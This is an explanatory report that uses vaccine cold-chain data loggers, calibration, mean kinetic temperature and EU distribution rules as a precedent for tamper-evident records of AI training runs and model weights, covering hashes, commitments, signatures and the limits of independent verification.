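# Cold-chain data loggers as a precedent for tamper-evident records of AI training runs and model weights

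## What is a cold-chain record, and what would an AI training record have to show?

A cold-chain record is a series of timestamped temperature readings that covers a medicine's journey from the factory to the place of use. The cold chain is the series of storage and transport steps that keep the medicine within its prescribed temperature range, which for many vaccines is 2 to 8 °C. *Tools and approaches to ensure quality of vaccines throughout the cold chain* (Kartoglu and Milstien, 2014) counts records as part of that chain, along with refrigerators, vehicles and procedures. The readings often come from a data logger, a device that measures a condition at set intervals and stores each result.

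An AI training record would document how a developer produced an AI model, from what data, with how much computing, and which files resulted. Outsiders have reason to want one because they cannot recover this history by inspecting the finished model. Many properties of advanced models are hard to verify directly, even for the people who built them, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

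### A vaccine shipment and a training run

Suppose a manufacturer sends vaccine by air and truck to another country's national vaccine store. The manufacturer is the shipper, the airline and trucking firm are the carriers, and the health ministry that runs the store is the consignee, the party that receives the goods. A medicines regulator may send an inspector to check how any of them handles the product. The World Health Organization (WHO) has a device specification for this journey, from the manufacturer's warehouse to the receiving country's primary vaccine store. According to WHO's *International Packaging and Shipping Requirements*, UNICEF and the Pan American Health Organization refer to WHO's shipping guidelines in all their invitations to bid, so a manufacturer encounters the rules before it ships anything.

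The consignee wants to know whether the vaccine went outside its temperature range on the way, for how long and by how much. Such a period is called an excursion. Heat weakens live vaccines, and freezing can ruin those that contain aluminium salts. Kartoglu and Milstien recall that in the early years of the global immunization programme, health workers could not tell whether heat had spoiled a vial. The temperature record is therefore used in place of a test of the product, but it shows only exposure, so somebody still has to judge whether the vaccine was damaged. In a study from Thailand that they cite, vaccine shipments went through freezing temperatures and the vaccine was unharmed.

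A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes them as the strengths of the connections in a network of simple processing nodes. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the mistakes the model makes on examples. A training run is that whole computation, and the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, as it proceeds. According to USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a reference guide written for the US Congress, the weights determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. They are stored as ordinary files, and whoever has the files can run the model.

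Compute is the amount of calculation a run uses. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips for 60 days. That makes 20,000 × 60 × 24 = 28.8 million chip-hours. If each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the total is about 4 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic on decimal numbers. These figures are invented but plausible, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the first and largest stage of training at weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Later stages change the weights again, so one finished model may come from several runs.

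Some developers own their chips and others rent them from a cloud provider. An outside auditor, working for a government, a customer or another developer, wants to check what happened. These roles only partly match those in the shipment.

| Role | Vaccine shipment | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| Starts the process and vouches for the result | Shipper | Developer |
| Has physical control in the meantime | Carrier | Cloud provider, or the developer itself |
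| Takes delivery and suffers if the goods are bad | Consignee | No close counterpart; customers and governments come nearest |
| Checks from outside | Inspector | Auditor |

The gap in the third row matters because an auditor receives nothing from a training run and may not even know that it took place, whereas a consignee can count the boxes on the loading dock and compare them with the order.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists properties that outsiders could verify now or soon, including the amount of compute and its use, the location of the chips, the origin of the training data, and whether the developer followed its declared safety tests. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) gives a more practical list of what a developer could record and tie to the finished file: dataset versions and sampling rules, training code, software environment, main settings, type of chip and drivers, start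 and end times, and fingerprints of the logs and outputs. That list includes the type of chip but not the number, so an auditor could not calculate the 28.8 million chip-hours from it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds questions that no description of a single run can answer. A verifier would want to know whether the declared workload is what ran, whether the same computers also ran something large and undeclared, and whether someone has assembled an undeclared cluster of chips. Proposals for answering these questions include devices, vetted by both sides, that sample traffic inside a data centre.

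### Hash, signature and commitment

Most proposals for AI records rely on a few cryptographic tools, which a short temperature log can illustrate. One is a hash, a short fingerprint of data that changes if any part of the data changes. A toy version starts with the number 1. For each reading, it multiplies the last fingerprint by 31, adds the reading, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder as the new fingerprint. The example log has four readings, including an excursion to 11 °C that a driver later edits to 7 °C.

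| Reading (°C) | Fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36 | 36 |
| 6 | 55 | 55 |
| 11, edited to 7 | 67 | 63 |
| 5 | 45 | 18 |

The last reading is the same in both versions, but its fingerprint changes from 45 to 18 because each fingerprint depends on the one before it, which makes the record a hash chain. *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for audit logs, builds its hash chain with SHA-256, a standard hash function. Any change, insertion, deletion or reordering breaks the chain from that point on, and a checking program can identify the first entry affected.

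The toy rule has only 97 possible results, so a forger would soon find other readings that also end in 45. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible results and is designed to make such a search infeasible. Security arguments for training records generally rest on the assumption that it does. For example, *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) assumes that a dishonest trainer cannot find two inputs with the same hash.

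A chain alone does not stop the driver, who can edit the reading, recalculate everything after it and present a log that ends in 18. But if the consignee receives the 45 on arrival, before anyone asks for the readings, it will know that a later log ending in 18 has been altered. The 45 is then a commitment, which is a hash that a party hands over now to bind itself to data it may reveal later. In practice the sender mixes in a secret random number, because otherwise the recipient could guess a short log by trying every combination. Commitments suit AI developers because they can bind themselves to a dataset or a set of weights without showing either to a competitor.

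To create a digital signature, the signer uses a private key to compute a number from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A signature on the 45 would show which logger, or which company, sent it. The same tools work on model files. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that documents training jobs. When a verifier uploads a model or dataset, the system checks its hash against the one it recorded during training.

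All this makes a record tamper-evident, meaning that others can detect changes to it, but does not prevent changes or ensure that the record is true. Sokolov (2026) points out in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that a signature proves the record came from a key held by the operator's software, but does not show what that software was.

### Four tests of a record

For outsiders to rely on a record, it must have integrity (nobody has altered it), accuracy at capture (each entry was true when it was recorded), completeness (it omits nothing relevant) and independence (the party it describes does not control it). Cryptography deals mainly with integrity, which can be worth little on its own, as the example of a clinic thermometer shows.

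In April and May 2011, US government inspectors visited 45 medical practices and clinics that gave free vaccines to children and whose staff kept temperature logs. The inspectors placed their own calibrated loggers beside the clinics' thermometers, took a reading every 15 minutes for two weeks and compared the results. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Vaccines for Children Program* (2012) reports that staff at one clinic had written down a safe refrigerator temperature of 40 °F (about 4 °C) when the inspectors' logger showed 23 °F (−5 °C), cold enough to freeze the vaccine.

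If this clinic had hashed its log every evening and sent the hash to the health department, the log would pass the integrity test, because the staff wrote 40 and the entry never changed.

It would fail on accuracy at capture, with a gap of 17 °F. The HHS Office of Inspector General said such gaps could come from inaccurate thermometers or from staff writing the readings down wrongly. At 38 of the 45 sites, at least one thermometer lacked the required calibration, a comparison with a reference of known accuracy. All 45 logs disagreed with the inspectors' loggers at least once, though small differences could come from rounding, since the staff rounded to whole degrees and the inspectors did not. Rounding alone cannot explain errors of 5 °F or more, which appeared in at least one freezer reading at 25 sites and at least one refrigerator reading at 24. The inspectors chose the sites deliberately,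 so the numbers do not describe American clinics in general.

The log would also fail on completeness. The inspectors assumed two readings per working day, which leaves out nights and weekends. Kartoglu and Milstien write that a thermometer shows the temperature only at the moment it is read, and they cite a trial in which staff with thermometers missed almost all the excursions that a 30-day logger caught. Of the 45 American sites, only 12 logged any out-of-range temperature in all of 2010, but over two weeks in 2011 the inspectors' loggers recorded at least five hours out of range at 34. Loggers can miss excursions too, because a spike can fall between two readings and a warm spot can lie outside the sensor's reach, as the trade outlet Pharmaceutical Commerce (2026) warns.

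The record also wasn't independent, since the clinic's own staff read the thermometer and wrote the log. The discrepancy was discovered because someone else brought a second instrument. These problems did not require fraud, and a hash would not have detected them.

A training log can go wrong in the same way. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a hash-chained ledger that links the training data to the finished model, but notes that its checks establish only that the entries are intact and traceable, not that the training was carried out correctly. An independent check, like a second thermometer, is also harder for training. Computer arithmetic rounds, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and thousands of chips do not always add in the same order. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), these differences compound over millions of steps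 until two runs of the same procedure end with different weights, which rules out repeating a run and comparing hashes. Short stretches are easier to check. Liu and Sharma replay individual training steps exactly, in runs of models with up to about 2 billion weights.

Most designs are weak on independence. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking training runs, notes that most existing tools examine the data rather than the training, and that none produces a record an outsider can audit independently. Liu and Sharma try to provide such a record by separating three roles: a trainer, a prover that writes the record, and a verifier that checks it. But the prover runs on the trainer's own machines and may collude with it. In the practical version, the separation depends on the assumption that the trainer cannot forge or modify a deliberately obscured program inside the prover.

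### Where the comparison comes from

No published work seems to compare cold-chain loggers with AI training records at any length, so any parallel between them is an inference from two separate literatures.

Writers on AI verification usually draw precedents from fields other than medicine, most often nuclear safeguards, where the International Atomic Energy Agency combines accounts of declared material with inspections, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite images. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says physical inspection has the strongest precedent of any method but is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Temperature loggers monitor continuously and cheaply, which is a reason to look at medicines as well. The UN Scientific Advisory Board likens cloud providers to airlines and banks, which have to check who their customers are. Sokolov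 uses a precedent closer to the logger, the flight recorder, which is trusted because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. Sokolov compares a software log to a logbook kept by the crew, who may themselves be under investigation.

Ideas have also moved in the other direction. *Auditable Real-Time Cold-Chain Monitoring with IoT and Blockchain Anchoring* (Doubiz, Banane and colleagues, 2025) describes a low-cost system that uses a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to rewrite, to make cold-room readings harder to alter. The blockchain would also preserve wrong readings from a badly placed sensor.

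*Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains* (Morrison, 2025), a talk, is the closest anyone has come to connecting medical regulation with AI records, though it discusses medical technology in general and does not mention temperature loggers. Tina Morrison spent 17 years in the US federal government, where she worked as a healthcare regulator. She says companies still send regulators their test reports as PDFs, many of them containing screenshots, which makes it hard to verify what a company did. Morrison was speaking for EQTYLab, which sells software for certifying AI computations, so she had a commercial interest in finding current practice inadequate. Her account is still a reason not to idealise medical regulation, because she says regulators have relied on "social trust" in the companies they oversee.

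## How does a shipment of medicine get its temperature record?

Before a logger can show that a vaccine shipment left its temperature range, the manufacturer has to set that range. It does so from stability data, gathered by keeping samples at fixed temperatures and testing how quickly they degrade. According to WHO's *Temperature and humidity monitoring systems for transport operations* (2015), the limits for transport may differ from those for storage, so a manufacturer can allow a vaccine labelled 2 to 8 °C to spend some hours above 8 °C in transit. The UK medicines regulator is stricter and, according to *Implementation of Good Distribution Practices*, a summary of the regulator's explanatory notes, applies the storage temperatures on the label to transport as well.

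A manufacturer can use tests at high temperatures to justify permitting short excursions above a medicine's storage range. For medicines kept at room temperature, harmonised international test conditions include six months at about 40 °C and 75% humidity. The United States Pharmacopeia (USP), which publishes quality standards for medicines, cites these conditions to support the excursion limits in its proposal *〈659〉 Packaging and Storage Requirements*.

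### Packaging and route

The shipper next has to prove that the packaging can keep the medicine within its temperature limits on the chosen route, which is called qualification. A passive box is insulated and contains a fixed amount of coolant, such as gel packs or dry ice, so it works only for a limited time. An active container or a refrigerated truck has its own cooling unit and works for as long as it has power. Suppose the journey takes three days and the manufacturer uses a passive box that stays below 8 °C for four days in summer. The box is adequate for the planned journey, but if customs held it for two more days, the medicine could get too warm.

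A shipper can send loggers along a route to see where the temperature rises. USP's *〈1079.5〉 Transportation Lane Temperature Mapping and Qualification*, a proposed chapter, offers best practices for this mapping and notes that the shipper often has no direct control over the transport environment. If mapping shows that boxes wait for hours on hot tarmac at one airport, the shipper can choose another airport or pack more coolant. According to *New USP Chapter &lt;1079.5&gt; Transportation Lane Temperature Mapping and Qualification*, USP took comments on the proposal until 30 November 2025. The chapter does not cover the packaging or the vehicles, which need their own tests.

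Qualification gives the shipper reason to expect that a typical box will arrive in good condition. It cannot show what happened to a particular box, so a monitoring device travels with the goods.

### Choosing a device

WHO advises shippers to write down what they need from a device before choosing one. They may need it to help decide whether to accept a shipment, or to find weaknesses in the transport system afterwards, and some devices are suitable only for the first purpose. The WHO supplement groups the devices by type.

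| Device | How it works | What it shows | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold chemical indicator | A wax, polymer or similar material changes permanently at a set temperature | The temperature crossed the limit | When, for how long or how far |
| Progressive chemical indicator | Colour advances along a paper strip while the limit is exceeded | Roughly how much exposure accumulated | When it happened, or changes within the limit |
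| Time-temperature integrator | A chemical reaction changes the colour, faster in heat | Accumulated heat | Individual spikes, freezing or dates |
| Electronic indicator | A sensor and chip compare the temperature with preset alarm limits | Which alarms went off | In most models, the readings behind the alarm |
| Data logger | A sensor takes readings at set intervals and the device stores them | A series of temperatures with times | Temperatures between readings or away from the sensor |
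| Vehicle system | Fixed sensors record air or product temperature, and sometimes door openings and defrosting | Conditions in the cargo space | Anything before loading or after unloading |

The chemical devices need no equipment to read, although people can misjudge a colour change. A shipper monitoring for both heat and freezing needs two of them. Electronic devices can monitor several limits at once, typically with an accuracy of ±0.5 °C. WHO also describes a hybrid, the electronic data integrator, which gives an immediate accept-or-investigate signal like an indicator and keeps a downloadable history like a logger.

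WHO's *Electronic shipping indicators* (2014, last revised in January 2022) is the specification for loggers that travel with vaccines to a country's primary store. It describes a single-use device with a sealed battery and preset alarms. The screen must show whether an alarm went off, and the receiver must be able to read it without a computer. The device must store at least the first violation of each alarm limit. The specification describes a download function as "unnecessary" and not expected to be used routinely. A device can therefore meet the standard without keeping the full series of readings, which is what makes a data logger useful to an investigator.

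USP's chapter on these technologies, *〈1079.3〉 Monitoring Devices*, describes how they perform and recommends ways to qualify them. *GDP in the US* reports that USP proposed it to replace an older chapter, 〈1118〉. WHO's 2015 supplement still lists 〈1118〉.

### Calibration

An accuracy of ±0.5 °C means that a logger showing 8.0 °C may be at any temperature from 7.5 to 8.5 °C. Two acceptable loggers side by side can therefore differ by a full degree, and one may record an excursion that the other doesn't. The WHO shipping specification requires ±0.5 °C between −5 and +25 °C for most of the loggers it covers, and allows ±1 °C outside that range. The UK regulator expects the same ±0.5 °C for refrigerators and cold stores, and a display that resolves 0.1 °C, though a finer display doesn't make the sensor more accurate.

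Calibration provides the evidence for the accuracy figure, and WHO wants it to cover the whole range over which the device will operate. A single-use logger comes with the manufacturer's certificate and cannot be recalibrated later. The owner of a reusable logger should have it calibrated against a certified and traceable standard once a year, unless there is a good reason for a different interval. Traceable means that an unbroken series of comparisons connects the logger to a recognised reference. For example, a laboratory compares the logger with its own thermometer, which was previously compared with a standard at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The certificate for a WHO shipping logger has to confirm such a connection to NIST, an accredited laboratory or another internationally recognised body.

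WHO's *Checking the accuracy of temperature control and monitoring devices* (2015) calls for a new calibration before the old one expires if the certificate is lost, someone replaces the battery, the logger suffers excessive heat or shock, or its readings look suspect. Ideally, an accredited laboratory checks the logger at three temperatures. Many places have no such laboratory, so WHO gives a procedure that vaccine stores can do with ice.

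To test a logger, staff fill an insulated container with finely crushed ice made from distilled water and add just enough chilled distilled water to saturate it. They cover the bath and wait at least 30 minutes for it to settle at 0.0 °C. Throughout the test, they must confirm this temperature with a calibrated reference thermometer that is more accurate than the logger. They then seal the logger in a plastic bag, squeeze out the air, cool it in water below 3 °C and push it deep into the ice. They keep it off the bottom because water is densest at 4 °C, so slightly warm meltwater sinks there and would distort the reading. If the logger's reading matches the reference thermometer's to within the logger's stated tolerance, it passes, and staff label it as accurate for a year. Otherwise they adjust or replace the sensor, or take the device out of service.

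The ice bath checks a logger only at 0 °C, and a logger that is right at that temperature could still be wrong at 8 °C, which is often the limit for deciding whether an excursion occurred. The method also requires a device with a display, unless the manufacturer supplies equipment for reading the device immediately. WHO notes that owners of the 30-day loggers commonly used in vaccine refrigerators replace the whole unit when its sealed battery runs out after two years, because recalibration is expensive and logistically complex.

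### From packing to arrival

On the day of shipment, someone at the manufacturer puts the logger in the box with the vaccine and presses start. A logger touching a frozen gel pack will read colder than the vials in the middle of the box, and one in the middle may miss warming near the wall. The packaging tests should show where the warm and cold spots are, so the shipper can place the logger near the spot that matters most for that vaccine or use more than one. WHO wants the shipper's written agreements with its carriers to specify where and when the devices go in, which type to use, and how the parties will collect and report the data.

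The WHO shipping logger starts recording 60 minutes after activation. The delay gives it time to cool down from the warm packing room, because otherwise every shipment's record would begin with a false temperature excursion. It also leaves an hour just after packing with no record.

The logger then measures the temperature at least every 10 minutes. Shorter intervals catch shorter excursions but fill the memory sooner. Most of these loggers must run for 40 days, which produces 5,760 readings at 10-minute intervals and 57,600 at one-minute intervals. Storing the first violation of each limit, as WHO requires, takes far less memory than storing either set of readings.

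The sensor also takes time to respond. WHO allows most of these loggers up to 10 minutes to register 90% of a sudden temperature change. By WHO's rule of thumb, a logger that takes the full 10 minutes registers 63% of the change in about 4 minutes. If the air around it jumps from 5 to 15 °C for 4 minutes and then returns to 5 °C, the sensor reaches only about 11.3 °C, and the stored readings may miss even that peak. Some delay is reasonable because a vial of liquid also takes time to warm, but the logger and the vial may warm at different rates.

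The box now passes from the manufacturer's dock to a truck, an airline, customs and another truck. A logger inside the box records throughout the journey, while a truck's built-in system covers only that truck's leg. But the logger doesn't record changes of custody, so an investigator who wants to know who had the vaccine during a temperature excursion has to compare the logger's times with those on the shipping papers. The WHO specification allows the logger's clock to drift by 10 seconds a day, or half a minute over three days, which is probably less than the error in a handwritten delivery time.

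The receiver at the national store presses stop. If nobody does, most of these loggers stop automatically after 40 days. The specification calls for a button that shifting cargo cannot accidentally press, because an early stop would leave the rest of the journey unrecorded. If the receiver opens the box and presses stop an hour later, the record also includes the temperature of the warm air in the receiving bay.

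The receiver can then make the permanent record with a photocopier. WHO requires a display that people can copy legibly. If a device cannot send its data to a phone or computer, WHO also rules out flashing symbols, because a photocopy might miss them. If a logger stores a full series of temperature readings, the receiver may need a docking station or the manufacturer's software to retrieve it, which WHO warns may be unacceptable in some settings.

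### Connecting the record to the medicine

The logger measures the temperature at its sensor. Because the temperature series doesn't identify the vaccine, people connect it to particular vials through serial numbers, the logger's position in the load, and paperwork.

Electronic devices have individual serial numbers, which let an investigator match a set of readings to a device and its calibration certificate. For a logger with an external probe, WHO requires the manufacturer to serialise the monitor and probe as one system. Chemical indicators may carry only a lot number, so someone could swap two from the same lot without the number revealing it. The shipping logger is glued to a moisture-resistant card that can be written on with a ballpoint pen, and the receiver copies its result onto the Vaccine Arrival Report. A complete file would also state which box held the logger and where in the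 box it lay.

The weak point is the physical connection between the logger and the medicine. Suppose a driver notices that a box is getting warm, moves its logger to a refrigerator and puts it back before delivery. The serial number is correct, the calibration is valid and every reading is accurate, but for part of the journey the logger was measuring the refrigerator's temperature. A worker can cause the same problem by mistake, for instance by moving vials into another box during a delay. A milder version occurs when a load of 40 boxes has only one logger, because the boxes at the edge of the pallet may warm up sooner than the one with the logger.

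A vaccine vial monitor avoids most of this because it is a small label on the vial and stays with the dose. The label, a time-temperature integrator, shows accumulated heat but not when the exposure occurred, so nobody can use it to establish which carrier was responsible. Logger data are more detailed but less firmly tied to the product.

Model weights are easier to match to their record than a vial of medicine is, because an auditor can check the file's hash against the one in the record. The auditor still needs separate evidence linking the file to the computation that supposedly produced it.

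### Mean kinetic temperature

Suppose the logger on this three-day journey stores a reading every 15 minutes, as Eupry's *USP 1079.2 explained* recommends. WHO's shipping specification would require a shorter interval. The logger collects 288 readings. A truck's cooling unit fails for two hours, so 8 consecutive readings are 15 °C and the other 280 are 5 °C.

The ordinary average is 5.3 °C. It understates the effect of the warm period, because chemical degradation speeds up faster than the temperature rises. Quality staff therefore often calculate the mean kinetic temperature (MKT), which USP (2012) defines as a single temperature that would cause the same total degradation over the period as the varying temperatures did. The formula derives from the Arrhenius equation, which describes how reaction rates depend on temperature, as *USP Stimuli Article on the Correct Use of Mean Kinetic Temperature*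 explains. For readings at equal intervals it is:

MKT = (ΔH/R) ÷ −ln[(e^(−ΔH/RT₁) + e^(−ΔH/RT₂) + … + e^(−ΔH/RTₙ)) ÷ n]

T₁ to Tₙ are the n readings in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15). ΔH is the activation energy, which is the energy molecules need to react, and R is the gas constant. The example uses ΔH/R = 10,000 K, which corresponds to an activation energy of about 83 kilojoules per mole.

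The calculation compares how fast the medicine degrades at each temperature. At 5 °C (278.15 K), the exponent is −10,000 ÷ 278.15 = −35.95. At 15 °C (288.15 K), it is −34.70. The difference is 1.25, so degradation at 15 °C is e^1.25, or about 3.5, times as fast as at 5 °C. Averaged over all 288 readings, the speed is (280 × 1 + 8 × 3.48) ÷ 288 = 1.069 times the speed at 5 °C. A steady temperature of 10,000 ÷ (35.952 − ln 1.069) = 278.67 K, or about 5.5 °C, would give the same average speed.

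That number is well within 2 to 8 °C, so someone who sees only the number cannot tell that the shipment spent two hours at 15 °C, which is obvious from the full series. A training run's total compute is a similar summary. The total in the earlier example would be 28.8 million chip-hours whether the developer used all of them on the declared model or a tenth of them on something else.

The result also depends on the period chosen. If the calculation covers only the 24 hours around the excursion, with the other readings at 5 °C, the MKT is 6.5 °C. If it covers 30 days, the MKT is 5.1 °C. A company could therefore get a more reassuring figure by including more uneventful storage time. The assumed activation energy also affects the result. For a product with twice the activation energy, the original 288 readings would give about 6.0 °C instead of 5.5 °C.

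The current American chapter on the subject is USP's *〈1079.2〉 Mean Kinetic Temperature in the Evaluation of Temperature Excursions*. Eupry, which sells monitoring services, says the chapter was released on 1 August 2025 and sets the period for calculating MKT at 24 hours for refrigerated products and 30 days for products at room temperature. Eupry says a refrigerated product may spend up to 24 hours between 8 and 15 °C if its MKT over those 24 hours does not exceed 8 °C. The two hours at 15 °C would pass, with an MKT of 6.5 °C. Eupry also describes a truck that warms to 14 °C for six hours while waiting at customs. If the load was at 5 °C for the rest of the day, its MKT is about 8.3 °C and the shipment fails, even though six hours is well under the 24-hour limit.

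USP's revised text warns that mean kinetic temperature alone is not enough to assess an excursion, according to *USP pre-posts Revision to General Chapter &lt;1079.2&gt; and Stimuli Article*. The assessor also needs to know how long the excursion lasted, the temperatures reached, whether any exceeded 40 °C, and the period used in the calculation. When a commenter asked whether a company must include all the data it collects during storage, USP answered that it must, as *USP Publishes Summary of Comments on Chapter &lt;1079.2&gt; Regarding Mean Kinetic Temperature* reports. USP also declined to set limits for repeated excursions, saying they indicate a lack of control, and left those limits to manufacturers. In its proposal for 〈659〉, USP states that time in cold storage cannot offset an excursion from room temperature, because cooling a product does not undo degradation.

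MKT cannot detect freezing damage. If the eight readings of 15 °C were −5 °C instead, the formula would give 4.8 °C. That is lower than the 5.0 °C for a journey without any excursion, so the frozen shipment would appear to have been kept in better conditions. The formula describes chemical reactions, which slow down in the cold, but freezing damages vaccines with aluminium salts physically, by making the particles clump together. A separate lower limit is therefore needed to catch freezing. In USP's "controlled cold" category, for example, the product may never go below 2 °C, according to the logger manufacturer Sensitech.

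### Accepting the shipment

The recipient usually has to decide what to do with the vaccine before anyone has analysed the temperature readings. Staff check the device, enter its result in the arrival report, and either move the shipment into normal storage or quarantine it until investigators decide what to do with it. With a WHO shipping logger, staff start from an OK or alarm symbol, whose meaning depends on limits programmed in advance for different groups of vaccines.

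| Logger type | Examples of vaccines | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A/B | Measles, yellow fever, oral polio | 45 °C or above for 1 hour; 30 °C or above for 10 hours in total; 10 °C or above for 20 hours in total |
| C | Hepatitis B, HPV, tetanus-diphtheria | 45 °C or above for 1 hour; 30 °C or above for 10 hours in total; −0.5 °C or below for 1 hour |
| D | The COVID-19 vaccine Comirnaty | −60 °C or above for 1 hour; −90 °C or below for 1 hour |

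A logger can therefore show OK even if the vaccine has not stayed between 2 and 8 °C. Type C has no alarm for temperatures between 8 and 30 °C, so it would still show OK after three days at 25 °C. Type A/B has no freezing alarm, so if the sender packs one by mistake with a shipment of hepatitis B vaccine, the vaccine could freeze without setting off any alarm. To prevent such mistakes, WHO requires clear marking and prints the cards in different colours.

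The card has instructions for the receiver to contact the procurement agency if there was an alarm. UNICEF's *E006 temperature monitoring devices* lists the possible outcomes: staff may use the vaccine if the exposure was within the recommended excursion range, discard it, or do a shake test if they suspect freezing. In a shake test, they shake a suspect vial and one they have frozen on purpose, then compare how quickly the contents settle. The test examines the vaccine itself, so it can correct a wrong inference from the temperature record.

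The two hours at 15 °C would not trigger an alarm on a type A/B or type C logger. A consignee with a WHO logger would probably put the vaccine into storage without learning that it had warmed. Under the American chapter, as Eupry describes it, a distributor who found the same two hours would have to document them as a nonconformity even though the MKT is within limits. The manufacturer would then decide whether the product was still usable.

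## Who owns the logger, and who holds the data?

The shipper usually chooses the logger, pays for it and receives its readings. European rules known as good distribution practice cover how companies store and transport medicines after manufacture. They do not require every medicine to have an unbroken temperature record from factory to pharmacy, or a neutral party to keep that record.

### Whether a shipment needs a logger at all

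The main European text is the European Commission's *Guidelines of 5 November 2013 on Good Distribution Practice of medicinal products* (2013). For every mode of transport, "it should be possible to demonstrate" that conditions in transit have not put the medicine's quality at risk. The Commission leaves the method open, but distributors should assess the risks of their delivery routes to decide where they need temperature controls. For temperature-sensitive products, they should use qualified packaging or vehicles, and any monitoring equipment on board needs calibration at least once a year.

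The Commission expects more temperature monitoring in warehouses than in vans, so a medicine can go unmonitored once it leaves the warehouse. Distributors should map a warehouse's temperature before using it, place monitors where the temperature fluctuates most and install alarms.

The ZLG, which coordinates medicines oversight for Germany's federal states, has confirmed this reading. *GDP* (short for good distribution practice), an English summary, reports that the ZLG does not require monitoring on every transport. A company that does without constant monitoring must assess the route, including trip length, season, time of day, weather forecast and vehicle equipment, and use the results in planning. It must monitor if it has made no such assessment, or if the assessment shows that the route needs temperature control.

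Suppose a wholesaler sends a refrigerated medicine to a pharmacy 40 minutes away, on a mild morning, in a box tested to stay cold for eight hours. The wholesaler may be able to justify sending no logger. Its evidence would be the box's test results, the risk assessment and the delivery time, which together predict the temperature without measuring it. If the van broke down for ten hours, the wholesaler would know that something had gone wrong but have no readings showing how warm the medicine became.

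The ZLG does not accept mean kinetic temperature in the risk assessment because it can hide short but damaging excursions, including cold that cracks glass ampoules. Calculating it would also require temperature profiles from all previous transports, which companies usually don't have.

European authorities disagree about how much warming a label permits. Germany's ZLG allows a wider temperature range in transit if the packaging or written confirmation from the manufacturer supports it, and notes that some medicines labelled 2 to 8 °C have proved stable for a short time at up to 25 °C. In *Good Distribution Practice for Medicinal Products for Human Use* (2014), a set of answers that are not legally binding, the European Commission says that a product may not travel at 2 to 25 °C for six hours even if the manufacturer agrees, because the storage limits apply at every stage of transport. A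 shipment that spent two hours at 15 °C could therefore be acceptable under the ZLG's answer but a deviation under the Commission's.

The European Commission requires an unbroken record in one situation, when a customer returns a refrigerated medicine and the distributor wants to resell it. The distributor then needs documented evidence of correct storage "throughout the entire time", including the delivery, the customer's examination of the product, the opening and repacking of the transport box, the trip back and the return to the distributor's refrigerator. But the customer supplies the papers, and a customer who hopes for a refund has a reason to describe the storage favourably.

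The 2013 guidelines still appear to be current. The European Medicines Agency's web page *Good distribution practice* refers distributors to the Commission's guidelines for the requirements. The entry on distribution in the inspectors' work plan, as reproduced in GMP Publishing's *EMA new plans for the EU GMP Guide*, is a question-and-answer document about checking for falsified medicines, due in the last quarter of 2026. However, the guidelines are based on Directive 2001/83/EC, which a new directive will replace, according to *EU Pharma Package*. The EU published the new directive on 3 December 2026. It enters into force on 23 December, and most of its provisions apply from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026).

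The guidelines also have influence outside the EU. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international association of medicines inspectorates, copied them almost completely into its own guide. According to *PIC/S adopts EU GDP Guidelines*, the scheme often changed "must" to "should" and dropped the section on the responsible person. Every EU distributor has to appoint this person, who may delegate the work but remains responsible for the accuracy and quality of the distributor's records.

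### Who does what

The company that supplies the medicine is responsible for its temperature in transit, even when another firm drives the truck. WHO also generally holds the shipper responsible, and says the shipper's contracts with carriers should specify how the parties will store the data.

The carrier is the party being monitored. Under the Commission's guidelines, a distributor must audit a contractor before the work begins and whenever it changes, and the contractor must permit audits at any time. The contractor may not subcontract the work unless the distributor has approved the arrangement and either the distributor or the contractor has audited the subcontractor. The contractor must also forward any information that could affect the product's quality. If a temperature excursion occurs, both the distributor and the recipient should receive a report. The guidelines impose no general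 duty to report excursions to the regulator.

These contracts matter because carriers need no distribution licence. The European Commission says carriers should follow the parts of the guidelines that concern them, but a regulator cannot penalise them by withdrawing a licence. A warehouse that a distributor rents from another company does need its own authorisation. The guidelines define transport as moving medicines "without storing them for unjustified periods of time", so people could dispute whether a pallet left in an airport shed for a weekend is being transported or stored.

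Airports can be a weak point for the data too. In Pharmaceutical Outsourcing's *Temperature Data Integrity and Security along the Pharmaceutical Supply Chain*, Erik van Asselt of the drug company MSD and two co-authors hold the product's owner responsible for the measuring equipment and the data system. Other firms along the route may work to a lower standard. Their example is an airport ground handler with its own cold rooms, whose data controls may not match the wholesaler's.

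Customers have limited access to temperature data. The Commission says distributors should give them information that demonstrates correct storage temperatures "if requested", which could mean a one-page summary instead of the full series of readings. It describes the purpose of checking goods on receipt as confirming that the consignment is correct, comes from an approved supplier and has no visible damage, but does not mention temperature records. Every distributor must also keep transaction records with the date, product, quantity, names and addresses, and in some cases the batch number, but these need not include temperature.

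National inspectors see the records when they visit. They then issue a certificate or a statement of non-compliance, which goes into EudraGMDP, a public EU database. A certificate shows that a distributor passed an inspection but does not certify any particular shipment. Inspections can also be far apart. In 2021, during the pandemic, European inspectors extended the validity of existing certificates, and they did not end the extension until after 2024, according to EMA. Between visits, distributors inspect themselves. The Commission allows them to bring in outside experts too, but not as a substitute for inspecting themselves.

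### What "third party" can mean

Several outside firms may be involved in a temperature record, and a seller can truthfully call any of them a third party, although each can vouch for something different.

| Third party | What it can vouch for | Independence from the shipper |
|---|---|---|
| Device maker | The logger met its specification when it left the factory | Limited, because the shipper is its customer |
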